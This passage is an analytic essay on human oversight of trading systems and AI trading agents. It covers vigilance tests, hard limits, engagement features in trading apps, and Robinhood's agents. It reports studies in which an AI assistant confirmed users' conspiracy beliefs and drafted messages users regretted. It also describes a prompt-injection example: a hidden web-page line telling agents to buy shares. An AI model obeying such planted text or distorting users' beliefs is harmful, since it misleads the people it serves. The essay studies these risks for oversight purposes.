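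Researchers can count missed errors by planting some, as Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did in 2023 with 27 radiologists. The radiologists classified mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for ten practice cases, then wrong for 12 of the next 40 cases. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual.

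The fund could run a similar test by slipping wrong orders into a trader's normal work and recording how many she stops and how quickly. It would also have to count the correct orders she stops, since she could catch every error by cancelling everything. A small test can mislead because, if she catches 9 errors out of 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

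Planting many errors creates a different problem, because people find things more easily when they are common. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures resembling X-rays of luggage for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 picture in 100 did. A trader tested with an error in every fourth order will therefore seem more vigilant than she is on an ordinary day. To plant 30 errors at a realistic rate of 1 in 1,000, the fund would need 30,000 orders, or 75 days of work at 400 orders a day. Airports test screeners during ordinary work by having X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, and they tell the screener afterwards.

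Planted errors must never reach the market. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading began on Monday morning. A fund should either use a simulator or put an automatic block between the trader and the exchange to stop any planted order she misses.

Testing one person's attention would have missed some of what went wrong at Citigroup. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Sending an absurdly large basket through a copy of the whole system could have revealed the missing limit and the filtered alerts. Running this test unannounced on a public holiday might also have shown how the covering desk would respond.

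Langer and colleagues warn that such tests need specialists and can be too expensive for small firms. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after staff or software change. They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. They and Green largely agree that a company should have to show that its oversight works. They are more hopeful than Green that good design can make it work, but so far they offer a research programme more than results.

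### What hard limits and stop controls do better

A hard limit does not depend on anyone noticing the error. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup introduced a hard block in London on any basket above $4 billion, which would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order before it left the trader's screen. It also lowered the limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million. Under the new single-share limit, a basket of 349 shares could still reach $87 billion, so it could not replace a limit on the total.

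Limits this high catch only enormous mistakes. If the trader had typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the new block would have let the order through, and catching the error would again have depended on a soft warning. A lower limit would catch it but would also stop some legitimate orders. No size limit will catch an order of the right value for the wrong company. Hard blocks make sense for orders that could not be legitimate, with warnings saved for doubtful cases, which should also leave fewer warnings to read.

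A hard block can weaken over time without anyone noticing. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by 5 per cent since the order arrived. The bank raised the threshold to 15 per cent when markets became volatile in March 2020, and did not review it until after the 2022 incident. Elsewhere in the bank, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, raising it 31 times. A limit that users can raise themselves is effectively a soft block. In 2021 a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders for about four months, and the bank sent more than a million orders in one share before it stopped them. The exchange noticed before the bank did, because the disabled check produced no alerts.

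Firms sometimes have a good reason to exceed a limit, and they can let a second person raise it if this is rare. If requests come all day, the second person may start approving them without checking, as can also happen when someone approves an AI agent's actions one at a time.

A stop control works on errors that nobody foresaw, and the person using it does not have to know the cause. The FCA requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Somebody has to decide to use it, which may take too long when prices collapse within minutes, as in the US flash crash of May 2010. Firms can therefore have a measurement trigger the stop automatically. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A program that made this comparison could have halted the router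 long before it turned 212 orders into millions.

Stopping cannot undo trades that have already happened, so the fund should also measure how long stopping takes. The Citigroup trader took about three and a half minutes to cancel the order after seeing the wrong number. In that time, the fund's algorithm would buy about 1,400 shares if it were spreading a purchase of 200,000 over a trading day of eight and a half hours, or 140,000 if it were buying them all in five minutes.

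## Checking whose purposes the interface serves

Nobody meant the Citigroup trader's screen to show a misleading figure. But a screen can also work exactly as its designers intended and still lead people to choices they would not otherwise have made. Suppose the fund's trader invests her own savings through a phone app. One evening the app shows a message that a company's shares have jumped, and she buys some. The message is true, nobody forces her to buy, and she can sell the shares the next day. But if her broker charges a fee for each trade, it gains from her purchase whether or not she makes money.

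She cannot tell whether the message changed her choice, because she doesn't know what she would have done without it. Comparing customers who receive such messages with those who have switched them off won't show the messages' effect, because keen traders probably leave them on. The broker could instead send the messages only to a randomly chosen half of its customers and change nothing else. If the two halves then traded differently, by more than chance could explain, the messages must have caused the difference.

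This alone would not show that the messages were steering anyone, because some messages are useful. A customer who learns that a company has lost its biggest client has a good reason to sell its shares. The best features to test are therefore ones that add no useful information, such as a flashing colour, a badge, or news of a price rise that does not predict the next one. If these change what people buy, they do so without giving anyone a better reason to buy.

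### What cheap trading made possible

Retail investors are people who invest their own money, usually in small amounts, and apps have made this cheaper and easier. Many apps charge no commission, and some sell fractions of shares, so someone with £10 can buy part of a £300 share. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports that four UK app firms gained 1.15 million accounts in the first four months of 2021, nearly double the number at all other retail investment platforms combined.

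Software can also give advice that small investors could rarely afford from a person. In 2019 Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied an Indian brokerage that had introduced a program to suggest a better-balanced set of shares for each customer. Customers who had owned shares in fewer than five companies spread their money more widely, took less risk and earned better returns. Those who had owned shares in more than ten gained almost no diversification. They traded more, but their average performance did not improve. The program also reduced some costly habits in both groups, such as selling shares that had risen while keeping those that had fallen.

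The program therefore helped the people who most needed it, but mainly increased trading among the others. Customers chose whether to use it, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide.

### Trading more and earning less

Trading more often is usually bad for retail investors. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found that between 1991 and 1996, the average household at a large US broker earned 16.4 per cent a year, while the most active traders earned 11.4 per cent.

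Barber and Odean later followed 1,607 investors who switched from trading by telephone to trading online. Before the switch, they had beaten the market by more than 2 percentage points a year. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and fell more than 3 points a year behind it. Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because people may go online after a lucky run. But the end of a lucky run would only bring them back to roughly the market's return, not 3 points below it. Barber and Odean blame overconfidence, which earlier success and easy access to data and trading may both have encouraged. If so, the online interface made it easier for people to make a mistake they were already inclined to make.

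Later research looked at what an app displays. In 2022 Barber, Odean and two colleagues studied Robinhood, a US broker whose app listed the 20 shares with the day's largest price changes, up or down. Robinhood's users bought heavily among both the big risers and the big fallers, while other retail investors were less drawn to the fallers. Over the next 20 trading days, the shares that Robinhood's users bought most intensely returned on average 4.7 per cent less than would normally be expected. The researchers accept that Robinhood attracts inexperienced people, but inexperience doesn't explain why they favoured the particular shares that the app listed.

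### The regulator's experiment

Gathergood and colleagues built a trading app for a randomized experiment for the FCA. They recruited 9,140 people in the UK, about half of whom already used trading apps. Each person received 50p of real money, shown as 10,000 experimental pounds, to divide among six companies' shares and three funds. During the five-minute experiment, participants could trade as much as they liked or switch to another screen and earn a penny for each short code they copied correctly.

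The researchers designed the market so that trading was pointless. All nine investments had the same expected growth, price movements were otherwise unpredictable, and every trade after the first allocation cost 2 per cent of its value. The best plan was to invest everything at the start and then copy codes. One group had the plain app, and each of the others had one extra feature:

- Flashing prices: prices flickered green or red, with arrows, when they moved.
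- Push notifications: every 15 seconds a message about a price change appeared, even while the person was copying codes.
- Trader leaderboard: a table showed the best returns from an earlier trial, and participants could try to climb it.
- Points and prize draw: most purchases earned points, which improved the chance of winning £10.

| | Trades per person | Share of trades in the riskiest investments | Codes copied |
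|---|---|---|---|
| Plain app | 13.6 | 36% | 15.1 |
| Flashing prices | No clear change | No clear change | 1.1 fewer |
| Push notifications | 1.5 more (11%) | 3.5 points higher | 3.8 fewer |
| Trader leaderboard | No clear change | No clear change | 2.2 fewer |
| Points and prize draw | 1.6 more (12%) | 2 points higher | 3.1 fewer |

The study's summary puts the increases in risky trading at 8 per cent with notifications and 6 per cent with points, though a rise of 3.5 percentage points from a base of 36 per cent is closer to 10 per cent. The notifications mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk shares, which may have directed people towards them. The points did not favour risky shares, so their effect is harder to explain. Across the whole sample, none of the features made investments detectably riskier by the end of the five minutes.

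The extra trades did not detectably reduce returns either, but the experiment could hardly have detected a reduction. Each additional trade lowered a person's return by about 0.1 percentage points, while luck typically moved it by almost 30. The loss is much clearer in the other task, copying codes. People with notifications earned nearly 4p less from it, out of about 15p. People with the prize draw earned about 3p less, and their chance of the prize was worth about 0.1p. Some may have enjoyed trading more than copying, but people with the plain app chose to trade less, though they could have traded just as much.

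Some groups reacted more strongly than others. The regression results imply that notifications increased women's trades by about 17 per cent and men's by about 4 per cent, and that points increased them by about 18 and 6 per cent respectively. The leaderboard increased trading by about 28 per cent among people with low financial literacy and by about 1 per cent among everyone else. The FCA defines low financial literacy as correctly answering at most one of three questions on compound interest, inflation and diversification. Flashing prices also had a larger effect on this group. People aged 18 to 34 finished with riskier investments under every feature except flashing prices.

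These comparisons between groups are less reliable than the main results. The researchers tested four features on two outcomes and divided people in six ways, which makes 48 comparisons. Chance alone would make two or three of these look significant, and the researchers found at least eight that did. Most of the differences are therefore probably real, but one or two may not be.

The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, had found a larger effect in a trial described in its *Staff Notice 11-796* (2022). According to JD Supra, the trial included over 2,400 investors, and those who received almost worthless points made nearly 40 per cent more trades. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the UK because their participants paid fees. In the Canadian trial, a list of the most traded shares made people 14 per cent more likely to trade those shares, although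 they did not trade more overall. A firm that counted only the number of trades would therefore miss such an effect.

### Customers of real apps

People may behave differently over months with their own savings than over five minutes with 50p. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025) therefore studied trading records from real apps between November 2021 and November 2022. Investment News NZ puts the sample at more than 176,000 accounts. The researchers classed apps with five or more attention-getting features as high and apps with none or one as low.

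The median customer of a high-feature app made seven times as many trades as the median customer of a low-feature app, and returns on the high-feature apps were significantly lower. After adjustment for age, sex and income, losses of more than 2 per cent of a customer's income for the period were 4.8 percentage points more common on the high-feature apps.

But nearly all of the difference in returns came from cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference, which are bets on a price movement, often with borrowed money. In this sample, only the high-feature apps offered them. People who already wanted such products may have chosen these apps to get them, in which case the features might be harmless. Or the features may have led people to buy the products, in which case ignoring the losses on them would hide the harm. The records fit both explanations, and the researchers say they have not shown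 causation. Bitcoin also lost roughly 70 per cent of its value over those 13 months, so the same customers might have looked successful in a year when it rose.

It is also unclear what these customers would have done otherwise. According to the paper, some might have gambled online, where people lose money much faster. A high-feature app could be worse for someone than a plain one and still better than gambling online. To separate these possibilities, a firm would have to switch features on and off at random for its real customers and track their purchases for a year or more.

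### Advice that gives no warning

AI assistants can influence choices more deeply than a flashing price, because they offer judgements as well as information. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that professionals who rely on AI can lose autonomy within their own field, even if the rest of their lives is unaffected. They use "autonomy" to mean making competent decisions according to values that are really one's own.

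Their argument about competence begins with ordinary tools. A worker can see that a shovel is damaged, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan. Such signs let people use a tool most of the time without thinking about it and examine it when something is wrong. AI systems usually lack these signs. They tend to be less reliable on cases that differ from their training data, but users often can't see that a case is different, and the system may attach high confidence to a wrong answer. Users therefore trust the system too much or too little, and can't tell which of their decisions are serving their aims.

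This is convincing for many systems but too strong as a general rule. The bird experiment suggests that knowing a subject can partly make up for a missing warning.

Buijsman and colleagues also argue that working with AI can change what professionals care about without their noticing. In an invented example, the fund installs an assistant that ranks companies by their expected profit over the next three months. The trader took the job to look after people's pensions over decades. After two years with these rankings, she may judge every company by its next quarter, although all the numbers were accurate and nobody argued for the change. If asked, she would honestly say she had chosen each share herself. The fund could test for this by randomly giving half its traders a three-month ranking and the other half a ten-year one. It would ask all of them to judge the same imaginary companies before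 they started using the rankings and a year later.

They accept that people can sometimes let a skill go, such as writing code without AI, but they worry more about people losing judgement and control over their own values. They recommend clearer warnings of failure and some deliberate friction when people make choices.

### How AI assistants treat their users

A year-long test of people's values is slow, so *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the assistants' replies instead. It uses AI models to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and to score the replies of 25 models out of 10. The tests cover six behaviours: asking for missing information, leaving the user's values alone, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and declining to become the user's partner or personal adviser. In one test, a student asks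 for help understanding a statistics problem but doesn't want to be told the explanation. A model that asked guiding questions scored 10, and one that explained the answer directly scored 0.

Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest for leaving users' values alone. The tests of this behaviour use deliberately odd values. For instance, a user who cares greatly about palindromes might have to choose between pursuing that interest and having more money. An assistant loses points for urging the user to choose the money, though a good friend might do the same.

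To score well, an assistant must sometimes follow the user's wishes and sometimes resist them. In the tests of important decisions, users give reasons, such as stress, for wanting the assistant to decide for them, but it should still leave the decision to them. The researchers acknowledge that the scores therefore depend on their view of what agency requires. They advise against treating the benchmark as a ranking, and call for randomised trials to find out how such behaviour affects real users.

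Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team considers people disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, or when their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a conversation rarely reveals someone's values or what happened next.

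| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Less than this, but above 0.01% for each |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

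Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In typical cases, the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or wrote messages to a romantic partner that the user sent unchanged. Some users later regretted these messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

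At a hundred million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 severe cases. But a rate this low is sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. The researchers report that its ratings were within one level of a person's over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this does not rule out such mistakes. The study also misses some severe cases, because an initial filter removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

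In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential also received more approval than average. A company that trains its assistant to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Sharma and colleagues also accept the interpretation that many people simply want to hand over decisions. They do not consider deference harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to parents and patients to doctors.

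### If every design steers

Every interface steers its users, so steering alone doesn't make a design manipulative. A list of shares, for example, has to be in some order. Heiko Jacobs and Alexander Hillert reported in 2016 that shares in US companies near the start of the alphabet traded more than others, presumably because people read lists from the top. A broker that sorts shares by name therefore steers its customers without meaning to.

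Help and manipulation can also use the same technique. Gathergood and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Marie-Hélène Broihanne in which worthless badges made people invest more in a risky asset when the badges rewarded risk, and more in a safe one when they rewarded safety. TradeInformer reports that four game-like features in a recent OSC experiment each increased diversification by 3.5 to 4.5 per cent. These features steered people just as the prize draw did, but towards diversification, which most investors would want if they understood it.

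Results alone don't show whether a design manipulated someone, although *Playing the market* calls the outcomes for consumers the key consideration. A person who knows the odds and buys cryptocurrency for fun may lose money without being manipulated, and a broker could trick a customer into a purchase that happens to make her rich. Sharma and colleagues' definition deals better with both cases because it depends on whether people's beliefs are accurate and their actions fit their own values. Its weakness is that someone has to find out what those values are, and the design may already have changed them.

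A firm can reduce this problem by asking people what they want before they see the feature. Suppose a broker's new customers say they intend to make two trades a month. The broker then turns on notifications for a random half of them. Customers without notifications make three trades a month and customers with them make five, so the notifications cause two extra trades a month and take people further from their own plan. The broker next tells the customers with notifications about this effect and what it costs them, and asks whether they want to keep the notifications, with neither answer preselected. If most switch them off, the feature was probably working only because people did not know what it did. If most keep them and are content with five trades, it is hard to call the feature manipulative, even if a regulator would prefer them to trade less.

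The same standard allows some features that restrict people. A hard limit on order size steers the trader more forcefully than any notification, but she would probably agree to it in advance. The slot machines that Timms and Spurrett described would do worse by this standard, since their misleading reels work best on players who do not know the odds.

Knowing who profits from an interface helps identify which features to check. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists trading fees, subscriptions and interest on customers' cash among the ways that UK trading apps earn money. An app that depends on trading fees has an obvious reason to encourage trading, while one that depends on subscriptions has less. But a firm can profit from a feature that also helps its customers, so the feature's effect on customers still has to be tested. Firms that already run randomized tests to see what increases revenue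 could also use them to measure their customers' results, as OSC's *Gamification Revisited* recommends.

The fund could test its traders' professional screen in the same way. Suppose a broker offers four execution algorithms and always lists the most expensive one first, and the fund's traders choose it 45 per cent of the time, perhaps for good reasons. The fund could ask the broker to show the four in a random order for a month. If the traders still pick whichever algorithm is at the top 45 per cent of the time, instead of about 25 per cent, then many of their choices depend on the order of the list.

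## Judging what is handed over to AI agents

A trader who always picks the algorithm at the top of the list is still operating the screen herself. If she uses an AI agent, she says what she wants and the agent searches, chooses and places the orders. Her control over the result depends on how well the agent carries out her instructions, which of its actions need her approval, and whether she can stop it.

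In 2026 AI trading agents became an ordinary consumer product in the United States. *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), from the comparison website Finder, dates their arrival at the broker Public to 31 March, at Robinhood to 27 May and at the crypto exchange Coinbase to 11 June. Robinhood, which has about 29 million customers, is a useful example because it offers two versions with different controls.

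### What a trading agent can see and do

In May Robinhood (2026) invited customers to connect AI agents from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. The customer opens a separate account and deposits money for the agent to trade with. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can place orders only in that account, but it can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Its other abilities include looking up live prices, simulating an order to see any warnings, and cancelling orders, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. At first agents could trade only shares. They can now trade options and cryptocurrencies too, according to a later guide by Finder, which earns money from some of the firms it covers.

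In September Robinhood launched its own agents inside the app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the customer named the agent, chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and told it in plain English what to do, such as buy $200 of Ford shares. A feature called Loops, which Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists as coming soon, would let the agent trade continuously or on a schedule.

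| | Another company's agent | Robinhood's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where can it trade? | In a separate account | In a separate account |
| Does the customer approve each trade? | Only if she has asked the agent to check with her, or has an approval setting that not all customers have yet | Yes, unless she switches approval off |
| What limits its spending? | The money in the account | The money in the account, and a cap she can set on how much it trades |
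| How does she learn of a trade? | A phone notification and a live list | A phone notification and a live list |
| Who bears the losses? | The customer | The customer |

According to Robinhood's page and Hammer (2026), in *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot*, approval is on by default, although Roberts describes it as something customers opt into. Switching it off moves the agent from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. At level 7, the agent informs the customer only after acting.

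If the broker's own system holds each order until the customer approves it, an agent cannot trade without her approval. But when she has only asked another company's agent to check with her first, the safeguard depends on the agent following that request, and Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions.

The separate account is probably the most reliable of these controls, because it works when nobody is watching. Suppose a customer has $20,000 with the broker and gives the agent $1,000 of it to buy shares. The agent can lose at most 5 per cent of her money, however badly it misunderstands her. But the account does not protect her privacy. Once another company's agent has read her records, that company's terms govern what happens to them.

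Robinhood also promises that customers can disconnect an agent at any time with one tap, though it warns in the same announcement that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Disconnecting helps only once a customer notices that something is wrong, and it may leave some orders in place. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested the company's own agent before its release, disabling the agent did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. The agent could also run a scheduled task as often as once a minute, so a tester who was away for two hours could return to the results of 120 runs. Customers' terms may differ, but any agent that trades unattended can act many times before its owner checks on it.

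### Whether customers get an institution's tools

NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, wants to give "the everyday person access to the same tools" that high-frequency trading firms have had for decades. Customers do gain some abilities that institutions already had. They can automate a trading rule without writing code, and an agent can follow more companies than they could read about themselves. An agent can also rebalance someone's savings every month, which doesn't require predicting prices better than other investors. The Indian brokerage's program, which helped customers who owned few shares to diversify, suggests that such uses could be valuable.

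The comparison with high-frequency firms is much weaker. Those firms trade in fractions of a second on specialised equipment, while a language model usually needs seconds just to read the news and reply. High-frequency firms also often trade against Robinhood's customers. The Information explains that Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms. The firms pay for these orders because they expect to profit from them, partly through the spread, and this works best when an order is unlikely to signal a wider price movement. Institutions also have staff who monitor their algorithms, while a retail customer has only a phone, although the Citigroup and Knight incidents showed that even staff may not be enough.

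There is little evidence that language models trade well. *Robinhood otvorio API za AI agente*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, describes a test in which the start-up Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies and told them to make as much profit as possible from decisions taken over hours. Only 6 of 32 results showed a profit, and the models' behaviour was highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in their instructions. The article does not explain how six models produced 32 results, or how much an investor would have made by holding the same currencies, so the test does not show that the models traded worse than people would have. Stephen Mackintosh, whose company finances Nof1, concluded that models without further training are unsuited to producing returns. He has an interest in that conclusion because Nof1 works on AI models for finance.

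In a longer test from 2025, Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues applied strategies based on language models to more than 100 shares over two decades of past prices. The advantages reported in earlier, shorter tests shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. Tests on past prices may even overstate how well language models perform, because the models' training data can include accounts of what happened next. The models that Robinhood now offers are newer than those in either test and may do better.

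Even a much better model could not help every customer beat the market. If a market returns 6 per cent in a year, its investors together earn 6 per cent before costs, so anyone who earns 8 does so at the expense of others who earn less. Tenev seems to accept this. In an interview quoted in The Daily Upside's *Good Vibes*, he said that telling an agent to make money is unlikely to be the best strategy if everyone does it. He expects traders to compete to write the best strategy in English. The average competitor would still earn the market's return minus costs, which may include a charge for running the model.

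Customers have so far been fairly cautious. A Robinhood manager told The Information in July that they were mostly experimenting, for example by comparing an agent's results with their own, and that some seemed to use agents mainly for research. Finder later reported totals of about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion of trades, or about $8,000 per customer, counting the same money each time it was traded. Roberts reports that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day in September, but finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes the same figure as uses of Robinhood's tools, which would include every price check. None of these figures shows whether customers made money.

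### Objections from regulators, lawmakers and investor advocates

According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the US broker regulator FINRA warns in its oversight report for 2026 that AI agents may act without a person's approval, go beyond what the user intended, make decisions that are hard to follow or leak sensitive data. FINRA also warns that general-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complicated financial tasks. It recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them. Robinhood's separate account and activity list fit this advice fairly well, but the company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, which is hard to reconcile with tracking them.

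That disclaimer is a central concern of a letter to the SEC chairman from Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, and five colleagues. They accept that AI may help investors make faster and better-informed decisions. Most of their 13 questions are about who has which duties, such as whether a broker keeps all its obligations to a customer who uses another company's agent, and when an AI developer would have to register as an investment adviser. They also ask whether the SEC has required approval procedures, transaction logs or limits on order size. One question covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A web page about a company might contain an invisible line telling agents to buy its shares, and an agent with approval switched off could buy them before its owner saw anything.

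The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July 2026 and urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on brokers' conflicts of interest that it withdrew in 2025. Finder's later guide still describes the rules as unfinished. Roberts reports Robinhood's position that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that following an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend. The analogy works for suggestions, but agents can also place orders, which a friend does not normally have permission to do.

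Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for investor protection, objects that typical small investors do not profit from trading more often, while Robinhood does. Barber and Odean's findings support her claim about investors. She may be right about Robinhood too, though The Information points out that an agent that reacts quickly to news could make a customer's orders less valuable to the firms that buy them. Robinhood would then earn less on each order but could still gain if customers placed more orders. Nobody has shown that agents make people trade more. A customer whose agent rebalances her savings four times a year might well trade less than she did when she checked the app every evening.

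### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose an agent proposes 200 share orders a day and its owner spends one minute reviewing each. The reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes, just over half of the 6½ hours for which US share markets are normally open. At ten seconds each she would finish in 33 minutes, but she would only have time to check the company, the amount and the price, not why the agent proposed the order.

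Careful review may not be worth her time anyway. If one of her 200 daily orders is a mistake that would cost her $30, and she always catches it, reading them all saves her $9 an hour. She could reasonably stop reading them, and automation bias makes it easier to stop. But if one mistake in a thousand would cost her $10,000, she needs a way to find that order among the others.

Programmers already face this problem, because coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of such requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that users were careless. Testing for carelessness would require planting harmful requests and counting how many users approved them.

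Anthropic had published more detailed figures a month earlier, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does after each message) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions may occur only because users approve fewer steps individually, since people who approve each step can refuse one instead of interrupting. The figures also don't show how often users should have interrupted and did not.

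Intervening after an AI agent has acted works better in programming than in trading. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while a trader who wants to reverse a purchase has to find a buyer and may get a lower price. A trading agent's owner therefore needs some control before the order goes out.

A broker could make approval of every order compulsory. That would suit someone who trades twice a month, and it would stop her from switching approval off on impulse. Someone whose agent places 200 orders a day would click to approve each one but hardly review any. She might do better to approve only the orders most likely to hurt her, such as any above $500, any in a company she has never owned, and any after the account has lost 5 per cent in a day. If five orders a day met these conditions, she could spend four minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. She would also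 need a limit on the daily total, because the agent could otherwise place ten orders of $499 without her approval, a weakness that Citigroup's limits on single shares shared.

A customer can also approve the strategy instead of the orders. Finder describes Composer, from the financial company SoFi, as carrying out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed. She can study a fixed rule properly once, but it will keep trading the same way after her reason for choosing it has gone.

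### The moral crumple zone

When an approved order goes wrong, the person who clicked "yes" is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

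One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the plant's controls had sent the command to close it. Operators concluded that the valve was closed and reduced the flow of cooling water. Elish argues that accounts of the accident focused too much on the operators' errors and too little on the design and organisation that had misled them. She makes a similar argument about the crew of Air France 447.

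Sometimes the human nearest to an automated system's failure has also done something wrong. In 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, that the software had never correctly identified the victim as a pedestrian, and that Uber's safety procedures were inadequate. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that vigilance research suggests people do badly.

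The fund's trader who presses "yes" forty times an hour is in much the same position. If the fund designed her job so that she could not check the orders, her name on each approval protects the fund more than its clients. Robinhood's customers are a less clear case. They choose to use an agent, decide how much money to risk and keep any profit, so it is reasonable for them to bear ordinary losses. It is less reasonable to hold them responsible for a fault in a model they cannot inspect, or for a screen that encouraged them to switch off approval.

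The employee testers' agreement went further. It made testers responsible, "regardless of whether you intended it", for any market manipulation by the agent, such as misleading other traders with orders it intends to cancel. A tester could hardly have spotted such a pattern from separate notifications.

Terms like these do not settle who is legally liable. US securities law voids contract terms in which customers waive its protections, but it is unclear which protections apply to an agent's choices. Foster and Sherman's questions to the SEC were largely about this.

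### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In a 2018 paper prompted mainly by the debate over autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can have meaningful control over a system without operating it or approving each action, as long as it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

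One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a certain share whenever its price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. The customer presumably likes the company and wants to buy its shares cheaply. If the price falls because the company has admitted to fraud, that reason no longer applies, but a simple program would still buy. A language model that reads the news might hold back and ask her, so it could track her reasons better than the simpler and more predictable program. But it might also hold back because of a false rumour. Nof1's finding about trivial changes in wording suggests a problem with tracking, because if two instructions express the same wish but lead to different trades, something other than the customer's reasons is affecting the result.

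She could test this in a simulator before depositing any money. She would give the agent the same instruction in five different wordings and see whether it made the same trades. She would then keep the wording fixed, change an important fact, such as the reason for a fall in price, and see whether the trades changed when they should.

Tracing looks harder to satisfy, because quite possibly nobody both understands the agent well enough and accepts responsibility for what it does. The customer accepts responsibility when she agrees to the terms, but she may have little idea of how the agent behaves in a falling market. The AI company knows more about the model but does not see her finances as a whole or choose her strategy. Robinhood's staff know how the order system works but disclaim supervision of the agents. The terms assign the losses to someone, but that is not enough for tracing.

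A broker could help by requiring customers to try an agent in a simulator first and by publishing how its agents behaved in past market falls. The theory leaves open whose reasons an agent should track when the people involved have different ones. Robinhood may want frequent trades, while the customer may want a comfortable retirement. An agent that tracked Robinhood's reasons perfectly would be under meaningful human control, but not under the customer's control.

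### Assistance, replacement and loss of skill

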